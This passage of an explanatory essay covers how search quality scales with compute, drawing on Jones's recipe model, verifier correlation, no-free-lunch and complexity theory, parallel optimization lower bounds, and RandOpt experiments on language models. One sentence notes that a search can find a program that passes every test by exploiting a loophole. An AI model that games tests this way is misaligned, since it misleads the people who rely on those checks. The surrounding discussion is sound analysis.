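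Jones restores steady growth without a fat tail by treating ideas as recipes. Each recipe can include or leave out any of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and 20 give more than a million. The typical best of that many draws from an exponential distribution is proportional to N. It is 6.9 for ten ingredients and 13.9 for 20. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, so does the quality of the best recipe.

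The number of valuable new ideas each year stays constant in Kortum's model, where each idea brings a large improvement, and rises in Jones's, where improvements are small. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have increased substantially, which he takes as support for his model. This evidence is indirect, since changes in what people choose to patent or publish would also affect the counts.

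Jones's model assumes that researchers evaluate all the recipes their ingredients allow, and each added ingredient doubles that number. His result therefore doesn't apply in the same way to a computer that uses compute on every candidate it tests. With an exponential tail, the computer still needs about 2.7 times as many draws for each additional unit of quality.

### Choosing with an imperfect measure

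So far the searcher has known each candidate's true quality. Real searchers usually rely on imperfect scores from a verifier. Suppose that true quality and measured score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean then has a true quality that is, on average, rz standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates therefore gains, on average, r times as much as choosing the truly best one.

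If the searcher's measure has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is on average 1.62 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. A searcher with a perfect measure would do as well with 12 candidates. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases the gain to 1.94 standard deviations. With the original measure, the searcher would have to test nearly 12,000 candidates to get the same gain.

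In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) found a similar trade-off in drug discovery. They modeled drug companies using a series of imperfect tests to look for the rare candidates that will succeed in patients. Raising the correlation between a test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many candidates.

This result comes from a model, not a comparison of real drug programmes. It could help explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 even though laboratories became much faster at screening. Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that the best tests tend to fall out of use because a test that predicts well leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only worse tests.

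The normal case may be too optimistic. If errors in the score have a fatter tail than true quality, the highest scores in a large enough sample come mostly from errors. Beyond some point, further draws lower the chosen candidate's average quality back towards the mean. For example, a program may pass all its tests by exploiting a loophole in them, and a longer search is more likely to find such a program.

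### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a method that learns from earlier draws has no advantage over blind search when averaged over all possible problems. In their setup, a problem assigns each of a finite set of candidates a score from a finite set, and every possible assignment is equally likely. The theorem counts how many different candidates a method tests and ignores the computation used to choose them. Under these conditions, all methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well on average.

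For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems, all equally likely. One searcher always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A was good or C if A was bad. Both find a good candidate within two tests in six of the eight problems, because the result for A gives no information about B or C.

Real problems are a tiny and unusual part of this collection. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit candidates, so the number of ways to label each one good or bad is 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion. Programs up to a million bits long can describe only a vanishing fraction of those labellings, and the rest are essentially random lists. Problems that people want to solve usually come from physical laws or other regularities, and similar candidates often have similar quality. A search method can exploit those patterns.

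Ciphers are designed to be an exception. With a good cipher, a 40-bit key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as any other wrong key does, so a failed attempt rules out that key but reveals nothing about the others. The theorem implies that a method can beat blind search only if its assumptions fit the problem, but it doesn't set a general limit on AI.

### The argument from computational hardness

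Some writers have argued that the difficulty of search problems limits what AI can gain from more compute. They draw on the theory of P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution within such a bound. NP includes all of P, along with problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, such as finding a route through a list of cities that is shorter than a given length. Tens of thousands of these problems are equivalent, so a fast method for one would provide a fast method for all of them.

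The writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people.

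The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first laying out the argument's premises. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard. Agents can solve only small instances of hard tasks, so the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than the others can. Slightly larger instances bring slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences even in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but finds every one of them questionable or false.

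Hardness results, like the results on serial problems, usually concern the worst case. Typical cases or approximate answers may be much easier. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well included chess and Go, which are also hard in the theoretical sense.

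Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster than the other or can get far more hardware. Gwern objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of compute and notes that an AI could at least copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent.

Small advantages can also have large effects in a competition. Gwern uses the ratings of the chess program Komodo in 2016 and Magnus Carlsen at his peak to calculate an expected score of 94% per game for Komodo. Ignoring draws, Komodo would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Advantages can accumulate over time as well, and many copies of an AI can work at once.

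The appeal to more hardware is the weakest of these replies. If each added unit of problem size doubles the work, as in key search, a million times the compute handles problems only 20 units larger. The replies about approximation and typical cases are stronger, because the work may not double on the problems people need to solve. Gwern refutes the argument for a general ceiling on AI but doesn't show that returns on compute are high. As the essay acknowledges, anyone arguing for limits on AI would have to work out how compute affects performance on particular tasks and what that performance is worth.

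Gwern lists several ways around a hardness result, roughly from least to most important in practice. The first is that the proof or conjecture behind the result may be wrong or may not apply.

### A presumed limit that turned out to be false

In October 2026 that happened to one of the best-known conjectures about hard problems, which concerned 3-SAT. This is a form of the satisfiability problem in which the formula is a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and holds if at least one of them has its required value. With n variables, there are 2^n assignments of true and false values to try.

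In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. A strong version, which covers formulas with longer conditions, is roughly that no method can do much better than trying all 2^n choices. Theorists used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

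AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods that refute both versions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the core method on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

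The improvement is enormous in theory but has no practical use. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that the exponent in OpenAI's method is at most a constant times n × log log n/√(log n). With a constant of one and base-2 logarithms, this bound would still equal n at 65,536 variables and would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

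The actual threshold is much higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that OpenAI's method will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard practical method in which a program works out why an attempt failed and avoids repeating the mistake.

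The refutation also leaves many other problems as hard as before. It gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they need new proofs. One example is the claim that no method for finding k people in a network who all know one another is essentially better than checking every group of k.

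Some other presumed limits have been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.371 in August. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had thought that a long enough pause in progress might suggest that 2.25 was the limit. He recounts in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI instead proved in November that no method built from arithmetic operations can have a smaller exponent.

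Whether P equals NP is still open. Many people have failed to find a fast method for the hardest problems in NP, but Gasarch does not count this as mathematical evidence that none exists (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof in November 2026 established that VP ≠ VNP, which is similar to showing that P ≠ NP, but for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof does not settle whether P equals NP, because such calculations may be much weaker than general computation (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

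In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P and NP differ and does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Either answer might change little in practice. If P equals NP, the method that proves it could be too slow to use, and if they differ, existing solvers and neural networks could still handle the problems people care about.

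## Theory: searches that learn from each trial

Adaptive search avoids the exponential growth in guesses of blind search by keeping partial successes. Suppose a searcher must find a hidden string of 40 bits, and each guess earns a score equal to the number of correct bits. A blind searcher ignores the scores and needs about 550 billion guesses on average. An adaptive searcher flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. Starting with 20 wrong bits, it needs about 144 guesses on average. With 80 bits, 40 of them wrong, it needs about 342, while blind search needs about 6 × 10²³. Each added bit doubles the expected number of blind guesses because every bit must be right at once. The adaptive searcher fixes one bit at a time, so its total is the sum of the guesses needed for each fix.

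When candidates consist of continuous values, a searcher can use the gradient, the list of the objective's slopes in every dimension. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. On a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, it comes within ε of the lowest value in about 1/ε² steps in any number of dimensions, if the slope is never more than one and the search starts within a distance of one from the lowest point. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps, whereas a blind search in 100 dimensions needs 1.3 × 10³⁰ times as many draws to halve its distance from a target.

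The price is waiting. Each step starts from the point that the previous step reached, so every step lengthens the critical path.

### Counting rounds

Theorists measure how much a search depends on earlier answers by counting rounds, the batches of queries that a searcher sends before reading any answers. They don't count computation between rounds. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, call the number of rounds a method's adaptivity. They allow polynomially many queries per round, meaning up to some fixed power of the number of dimensions d, such as d² or d³.

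The number of rounds a search needs depends on what the searcher can learn from each score. When the score is the number of correct bits, a searcher can find a 40-bit string in one round of 41 guesses, by trying one string and the 40 strings that differ from it in one bit. If the score instead counts only the correct bits before the first wrong one, no bit affects the score until all the bits before it are right. A searcher who makes one guess at a time can then correct the first wrong bit after each score and needs at most 41 guesses. With 1,024 guesses per round, the searcher can try every setting of the next ten bits and finish in four rounds. Finishing in two rounds takes about a million guesses per round.

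Each doubling of the number of trials in a round gains one more bit of information per round. Similarly, doubling the number of machines in a brute-force key search lengthens the key they can find in a given time by only one bit. Trials in the same round can't learn from each other because they are all chosen before any of their results are known.

### Convex functions in many dimensions

Balkanski and Singer study non-smooth convex functions, whose slope can change abruptly, as it does at the bottom of a V. They prove that for roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds, no method with polynomially many queries per round can improve on the rate of methods that make one query per round. The worst-case error after r rounds is still of order 1/√r. Arkadi Nemirovski published a similar result in 1994 for a search region of a different shape.

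*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) extends the limit to smooth functions and to many other ways of measuring distance. In most of these cases, if the dimension is high enough, parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of about ln d, unless the number of queries grows exponentially with d. With that many queries, a searcher could cover the whole space with a fine grid and pick the best point in one round.

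The proofs work by hiding the route to the minimum. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain Nemirovski's construction, which starts with N hidden directions v₁ to v_N, drawn at random and at right angles to one another. The function is

f(x) = the largest of vᵢ · x − iγ, for i from 1 to N

Here vᵢ · x is how far the point x lies along the i-th direction, and γ sets a small penalty that grows with i. To reach the minimum, the searcher must move backwards along all N directions, which lowers f to −1/√N or less. But from each answer, the searcher learns only the direction whose term is largest.

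In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any point chosen without knowledge of it. The terms for undiscovered directions are therefore close to their handicaps, and the next direction in line always has a larger term than later ones. Even a whole batch of queries can reveal only that one new direction. After N − 1 rounds the last direction is still unknown, so the searcher cannot have moved far along it.

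In a million dimensions, for example, a query at distance one from the centre typically has a component of about 0.001 along a hidden direction. The chance that this component exceeds 0.01 is below 10⁻²², so a batch of a trillion queries would almost certainly contain no such query. With eight hidden directions and a handicap of 0.02, the lowest value of f is below −0.35, but after seven rounds of a trillion queries each, the searcher would almost certainly have found no value below −0.18.

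The handicaps also limit the proof to about d^(1/3) directions, because with more than that the last handicaps exceed 1/√N and the argument fails. Bubeck and colleagues add a second function, a wall, so that queries far from the centre don't reveal the hidden directions. This allows smaller handicaps and extends the limit to about √d rounds.

Parallel queries help beyond √d rounds. Bubeck and colleagues' method uses each batch of queries to model a smoothed version of the function near the current point, and it needs about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds to reach an error of ε. In a million dimensions, gradient descent reaches an error of 0.1 in about 100 steps, and no parallel method can do much better. For an error of 0.001, gradient descent needs about a million steps, while the parallel method needs about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the parallel method makes about 10¹⁶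 queries in those rounds, ten billion times as many as gradient descent.

*Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in ℓp Geometries* (Nie, Shyam and Bullins, 2026) finds a similar pattern under other measures of distance. Parallel queries can help a search with a strict accuracy target but cannot help one with a modest target. For most of these measures, it is unknown whether parallel queries can help over some range of targets in between.

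### Functions with more than one dip

When a function has several dips, finding the lowest can be too hard, so searchers often settle for a stationary point, where the slope is almost zero. For a smooth function, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps to bring the slope down to ε. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* that when the dimension is high, no method can improve on that order, even with polynomially many parallel queries per round.

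Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, proves a corresponding result for functions that have both dips and corners. A function is weakly convex if adding a bowl of fixed steepness, (ρ/2) times the squared distance from the centre, makes it convex. Let G be the steepest slope allowed, Δ the height of the starting point above the function's lowest value, and ε the slope that the searcher wants to reach at a nearby point. When ε is small enough, the best possible number of rounds is of order

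ρG²Δ/ε⁴

so halving ε multiplies the rounds by 16. A standard method with one query per round achieves this. The order stays the same for any fixed number of parallel queries, and even for polynomially many, although each answer in Liu's model gives the exact value of the function and every slope at a corner.

The result requires a very large number of dimensions, of order (G/ε)¹⁴ times a logarithm. Liu's proof also assumes that G is at least about 350 times ε, so (G/ε)¹⁴ is at least roughly 4 × 10³⁵. If the starting point is not too far above the lowest value, the proof needs fewer dimensions, but still more than 10²⁰. Parallel queries might be just as useless in far fewer dimensions, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

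In one dimension, parallel queries greatly reduce the number of rounds a search needs. Liu describes a search that keeps three points, the middle one at least as low as the other two, so a local minimum must lie between the outer points. Each round tests P evenly spaced points in that interval, then narrows it to the span between the lowest point's two neighbours. The search takes on the order of 1 + log(ρΔ/ε²)/log(P + 1) rounds. If ρΔ/ε² is a million, the ratio of logarithms is about 20 with one query per round and 2 with 999.

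### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms search without gradients. In each round, called a generation, a simple one makes λ copies of its best candidate, flips a few random bits in each copy, tests them all and keeps the best. λ is the population size.

Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, prove a limit for every method that makes each new candidate from a single earlier one and treats all positions and both bit values alike. To find a particular string of n bits, such a method needs a number of tests of order at least

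λn/ln λ + n ln n

The n ln n part is roughly the number of tests the warmer-or-colder rule needs with one trial at a time. The λn/ln λ part arises because a large batch adds little progress per round. The chance that a copy gains z correct bits at once falls exponentially with z, so the best of λ copies gains only about ln λ bits, just as the largest of λ draws from an exponential distribution grows with ln λ. Gaining n bits therefore takes about n/ln λ rounds of λ tests each, or λn/ln λ tests in total.

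Dividing the total by λ gives the number of rounds:

n/ln λ + (n ln n)/λ

When λ is small, (n ln n)/λ is the larger term, and doubling λ nearly halves the number of rounds. When λ is large, n/ln λ is the larger term, and halving the rounds requires squaring λ. Speedup changes from linear to logarithmic where the two terms are equal, at λ/ln λ = ln n. For n = 10,000, ln n is 9.2, so the change happens at a λ of about 32, ignoring constants.

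Rodionova, Antonov and colleagues (2019), in *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates*, ran this kind of algorithm on strings of 10,000 bits, with the number of correct bits as the score. The table compares their averages over 100 runs with the formula, taking every constant as one. (For a single copy, where ln λ is zero, the formula uses one instead.)

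| Copies per round (λ) | Rounds by the formula | Measured rounds | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,103 | 147,008 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 13,553 | 16,373 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 4,398 | 5,254 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 3,093 | 3,790 | 38.8 |
| 400 | 1,899 | 2,486 | 59.1 |
| 3,200 | 1,268 | 1,776 | 82.8 |

Ten copies make the search nine times as fast. Going from 100 copies to 3,200 multiplies the tests per round by 32 but cuts the number of rounds by only a little more than half. This algorithm flips bits at a fixed average rate. A version that adjusts the rate as it runs needed 1,227 rounds with 3,200 copies, fewer than the fixed-rate version, but its speedup still isn't linear.

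The cut-off is much higher when improvements are harder to find. Lehre and Sudholt show that speedup stays linear up to a population of order n if the score counts only the correct bits before the first wrong one. Progress requires flipping that wrong bit, which takes about n random trials, and many processors can share those trials as efficiently as they share a key search.

The algorithm in Lässig and Sudholt (2018), *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, sets its population size automatically. It doubles the population after every round without an improvement and resets it to one after a success. If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next improvement, running one trial per round takes 1,000 rounds on average. Doubling takes fewer than 12 rounds and at most 2,000 trials on average. Parallel trials can therefore shorten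 the wait for each improvement, but the improvements still have to come one after another.

Lehre and Sudholt's limit also applies to functions with very many good solutions, and to the time needed to get close to a good solution. It does not cover methods that combine two earlier candidates, a common step in evolutionary algorithms. It also does not cover the method that finds a string in a single round of n + 1 guesses when the score is the number of correct bits, because that method flips chosen positions instead of random ones.

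### Buying fewer rounds on a grid

In a space with few dimensions, a searcher can finish in fewer rounds by making more queries. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (Brânzei and Li, 2021) studies the search for a local minimum on a grid, meaning a point no higher than any of its neighbours. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, a searcher with only one round may have to query all million points.

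With two rounds, the searcher can divide the grid into 100 squares, each 100 points wide, and query the edges of all of them, about 40,000 points. It then queries all 10,000 points in the square that contains the lowest edge point, for a total of about 50,000 queries. That square must contain a local minimum, because a path that always runs downhill from the lowest edge point could leave the square only through a lower edge point, and there isn't one. With three rounds, the searcher can start with 16 squares, each 250 points wide, then divide the chosen one into 25 smaller squares and query their edges, and finally query every point in one of those. This takes about 23,000 queries.

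For a grid with n points along each of d dimensions and a fixed number of rounds k, Brânzei and Li prove that the best possible number of queries is of order n raised to the power

(d^(k+1) − d^k)/(d^k − 1)

In two dimensions, the exponent is 2 for one round, 4/3 for two and 8/7 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Making random choices does not improve these exponents.

Trading more queries for fewer rounds can be worthwhile in a few more dimensions. With six dimensions and 100 points along each, an older randomized method needs about a million queries, nearly all of them one after another. Repeatedly dividing the grid takes about ten billion queries but only a handful of rounds, ignoring constants. That is 10,000 times as many queries in about 100,000 times fewer rounds. However, the number of queries needed for dividing grows as n^(d−1), so each added dimension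 multiplies it by n. In the setting of Diakonikolas and Guzmán, the dimension is high and the number of queries can grow only polynomially with it, which rules out this kind of trade.

### How far the theorems reach

The lower bounds concern worst cases. Nemirovski's function has a hidden order of directions because the proof requires one, and a function from a practical problem may have no such order. The bounds also assume that the searcher learns about the function only by querying points, and a searcher who knows more about its form can often do better. For instance, if the searcher knows that the function is a bowl whose slopes change in proportion to position, d + 1 gradients from a single round determine the whole function, and the searcher can calculate the lowest point without further queries.

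Balkanski and Singer describe a less obvious exception, the problem of choosing a limited number of items when each added item contributes less as the selection grows, such as security cameras whose views overlap. Older methods that guaranteed a solution's quality needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of items available. In 2018 researchers found methods that need only about the logarithm of the number of items.

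The theorems also don't rule out gains from using many machines within one query. Diakonikolas and Guzmán point out that parallel computing is very useful for calculating the gradient at a single point. In machine learning, the objective is a sum over many training examples, so each machine can handle some of them. Beyond a critical batch size, though, adding examples to each step saves little time.

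Diffusion models show how much the assumptions matter. *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) treats the trained network as a black box that is accurate on average but may be badly wrong on rare inputs. It proves that some distributions in d dimensions take at least about d^(1/3) rounds to sample, even with polynomially many queries per round. In its construction, the black box gives useful information about one block of values only if the query already fits all earlier blocks, much like the score that stops counting at the first wrong bit.

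This is consistent with the theorem in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a fixed number of steps is enough for a diffusion model. That theorem applies when the intrinsic dimension of the output stays fixed as problems grow, whereas in Kou and Wang's construction it grows too. Methods that provably sample in fewer rounds rely on further assumptions about the network, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change with its input.

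## Experiments on how common good solutions are

### From settings to weights

Before training a neural network, an engineer must choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Many engineers used to try every combination on a grid. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared grids with random trials on image-classification tasks. For small networks, random trials found settings at least as good as the grid's in a small fraction of the computing time. Only a few settings mattered on most data sets, so the effective dimension was low. These settings differed between data sets, so an engineer could not safely decide in advance which ones to ignore.

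Random trials did less well on deep belief networks, an early type of deep network with 32 settings to choose. Random trials matched a careful mix of expert judgement and grids on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on two. Later methods such as Bayesian optimization automate some of that judgement by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial.

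Researchers have since looked for low effective dimension in a network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricted training to random slices of the weight space that had far fewer dimensions. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent case in which a language model reached 91% on school maths problems after training that adjusted only 13 numbers. Even with so few dimensions, random draws can still fail to find a good solution if every number must be fairly precise.

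### Solution density around trained weights

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, and then through post-training, which adapts it to particular tasks. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often a small random change to the pretrained weights improves a model. If θ stands for the weights and s(θ) for the model's score on a task, they define the solution density for a margin m as

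δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here ε is a list of random changes, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. When the score is accuracy, δ(0.05) is the share of such lists that raise accuracy by at least five percentage points.

Gan and Isola made 1,000 random changes to each of several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Density rose with model size at several margins. In a test of 500 changed copies per model, the share that scored at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

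Those shares overstate how common real improvements are. A change that altered some answers without making the model better or worse overall would match or beat the original about half the time. The shares mainly show that random changes harm large models less often than small ones. The rise in density at margins of several points is better evidence of improvement.

Most of the good changes helped only on particular tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 changed copies on seven tasks covering maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The rankings agreed less for larger models, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others. Measurement error would also make rankings disagree, but it can't explain why copies chosen for high scores on one set of questions also did better on new ones. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights,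 the best copy scored 67.9% on new GSM8K questions, compared with 58.8% for the original.

### Three regimes in a small experiment

To find out what makes good weight changes common, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. The network predicted the next value from a stretch of a curve, then used its own predictions to continue. They pretrained it in three different ways and, after each, tested 1,000 random changes to its weights on a straight line.

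Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights barely affected the network's output, and none brought it close to the line. Good weights were too far away for such changes to reach. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines, steps and other shapes, different changes produced different plausible continuations, and the best followed the line well. Gan and Isola call this regime a thicket. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes had almost nothing left to improve.

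The experiment suggests that thickets form when pretraining covers a variety of tasks, including some similar to the test task. Gan and Isola leave open whether thickets in language models have the same cause.

### Random guessing as a training method

If good changes to a model's weights are common enough, random guessing can replace post-training. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes N copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores every copy on a small set of questions, usually 200, and keeps the best K. All K copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The main experiments used 5,000 copies and kept 50.

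Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly perturb the weights and combine the results into an update. With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat these methods in most tests on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. RandOpt had the advantage of taking a vote among 50 answers, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave only one. When those models also took a vote, their accuracy rose, and the gaps between methods narrowed as training continued.

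RandOpt's clearest advantage is its short critical path. The copies don't communicate during the search, so enough machines can test them all in one round, whereas the other methods took hundreds of sequential updates. Searching 2,000 copies of a seven-billion-weight model took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 GH200 processors. The other methods did not match RandOpt's accuracy in one update, even with larger batches. On GSM8K, the best single update reached 83.5% with GRPO and 78.0% with PPO, compared with 87.1% for RandOpt, which again benefited from its vote.

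When K copies vote, every later question requires K answers instead of one. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 questions takes a million answers, and a vote among 50 copies takes another million over the next 20,000 questions.

Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of others, can remove most of the compute needed to run many copies. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, a vote among 50 copies scored 76.4% on GSM8K, and a single model trained on the copies' answers scored 74.9%. Distillation added about 2% to the training compute, but the extra training steps had to run in sequence.

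A distilled model can also become the starting point for another search. In MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* (2026), four rounds of guessing and distillation brought a single model with seven billion weights to 92.9% on GSM8K. Evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same compute. RandOpt runs in a single parallel round, but these four rounds had to run in sequence because each search started from the previous distilled model.

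### Formatting, voting and reasoning

Some of the gains came from better formatting, because an automatic checker may reject a correct number that isn't in the required place. Gan and Isola examined 1,319 GSM8K questions answered by a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights. With RandOpt, the model answered 86.7% correctly. Of all the questions, 19.0% were newly correct because RandOpt fixed the format of an answer that was already right, and another 12.3% because it corrected a wrong answer. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. GRPO also gained much of its accuracy this way.

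A vote can correct occasional mistakes even if no copy is better than the original, so the 12.3% is not all evidence of better reasoning in individual copies. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains, then tried to get them by changing the model's logits (the scores it gives to each possible next token) instead of its weights. They generated random lists of adjustments, with one adjustment per token, and kept each list fixed across all questions. They then selected the best 50 lists and took a vote, as RandOpt does with copies.

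The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, on five of their seven tasks. The fourth column shows the results when the original model answered each question 50 times, with some randomness, and the most common answer counted.

| Task | Original, one answer | RandOpt, 5,000 tried | Original, vote of 50 | Changed logits, 1,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
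| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

On this model, voting alone produced most of the gain. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached at most 34.3% by voting alone and 37.4% with RandOpt. When Dufour and colleagues gave both selection methods 5,000 tries, changing the logits and changing the weights produced statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

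RandOpt's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that nearby weight settings produce better reasoning. For the density measurements, Gan and Isola scored each changed copy separately, without a vote, but a copy may still score higher because it favours certain tokens. Dufour and colleagues found that a simple linear estimate of how the noise shifts the logits reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's preferred token. They don't rule out useful structure in the weights, and the largest model in their language experiments had seven billion weights, well below the size at which Gan and Isola measured the highest density.

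### Telling good copies from lucky ones

Cendra and colleagues replaced RandOpt's independent draws with Bayesian optimization in a random 64-dimensional slice of the weight space. The best copy of the model found in 200 trials usually matched or beat the best of 1,000 random copies. On Countdown, a model with 0.5 billion weights reached 9.3% with Bayesian optimization, compared with 6.8% for random draws. Most of the other differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

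The better search also found more copies that scored well only by luck. On MATH-500, Bayesian optimization scored highest on the questions used for selection, but the copies it chose did worse than the original model on new questions. In a GSM8K run, roughly the top quarter of copies scored between about 80% and 88% on the selection questions, but all of these scored about 68% on the test. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the final accuracy by more than two points. Beyond a certain point, using compute to measure copies more accurately helped more than searching further.

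Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (2026), starts from the premise that a high density of experts does not make them easy to find. Using a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights on Countdown, he compared RandOpt's kind of search with searches confined to a few directions. Both used the same total number of queries, and the program had to choose a copy without using test results. The confined searches won two of four comparisons and lost two. They did better when Lžičař chose copies by their test scores, which nobody could do in practice, so the searches had drawn good copies that the selection step missed. Four comparisons on one task do not establish which kind of search is better, but the result is consistent with Cendra and colleagues' view that selection can be the bottleneck.

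### Evolution strategies with billions of weights

Evolution strategies also add random noise to copies of a model, but they use every copy's score to adjust the original. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each round converts the scores of N copies into Z, the number of standard deviations above or below that round's average. It then changes the weights by

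(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_N ε_N)

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling and α sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the noise in above-average copies and away from the noise in below-average ones.

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per round for models with up to eight billion weights, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match the reinforcement learning methods. The accuracy results come from one task, but Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for every run of evolution strategies.

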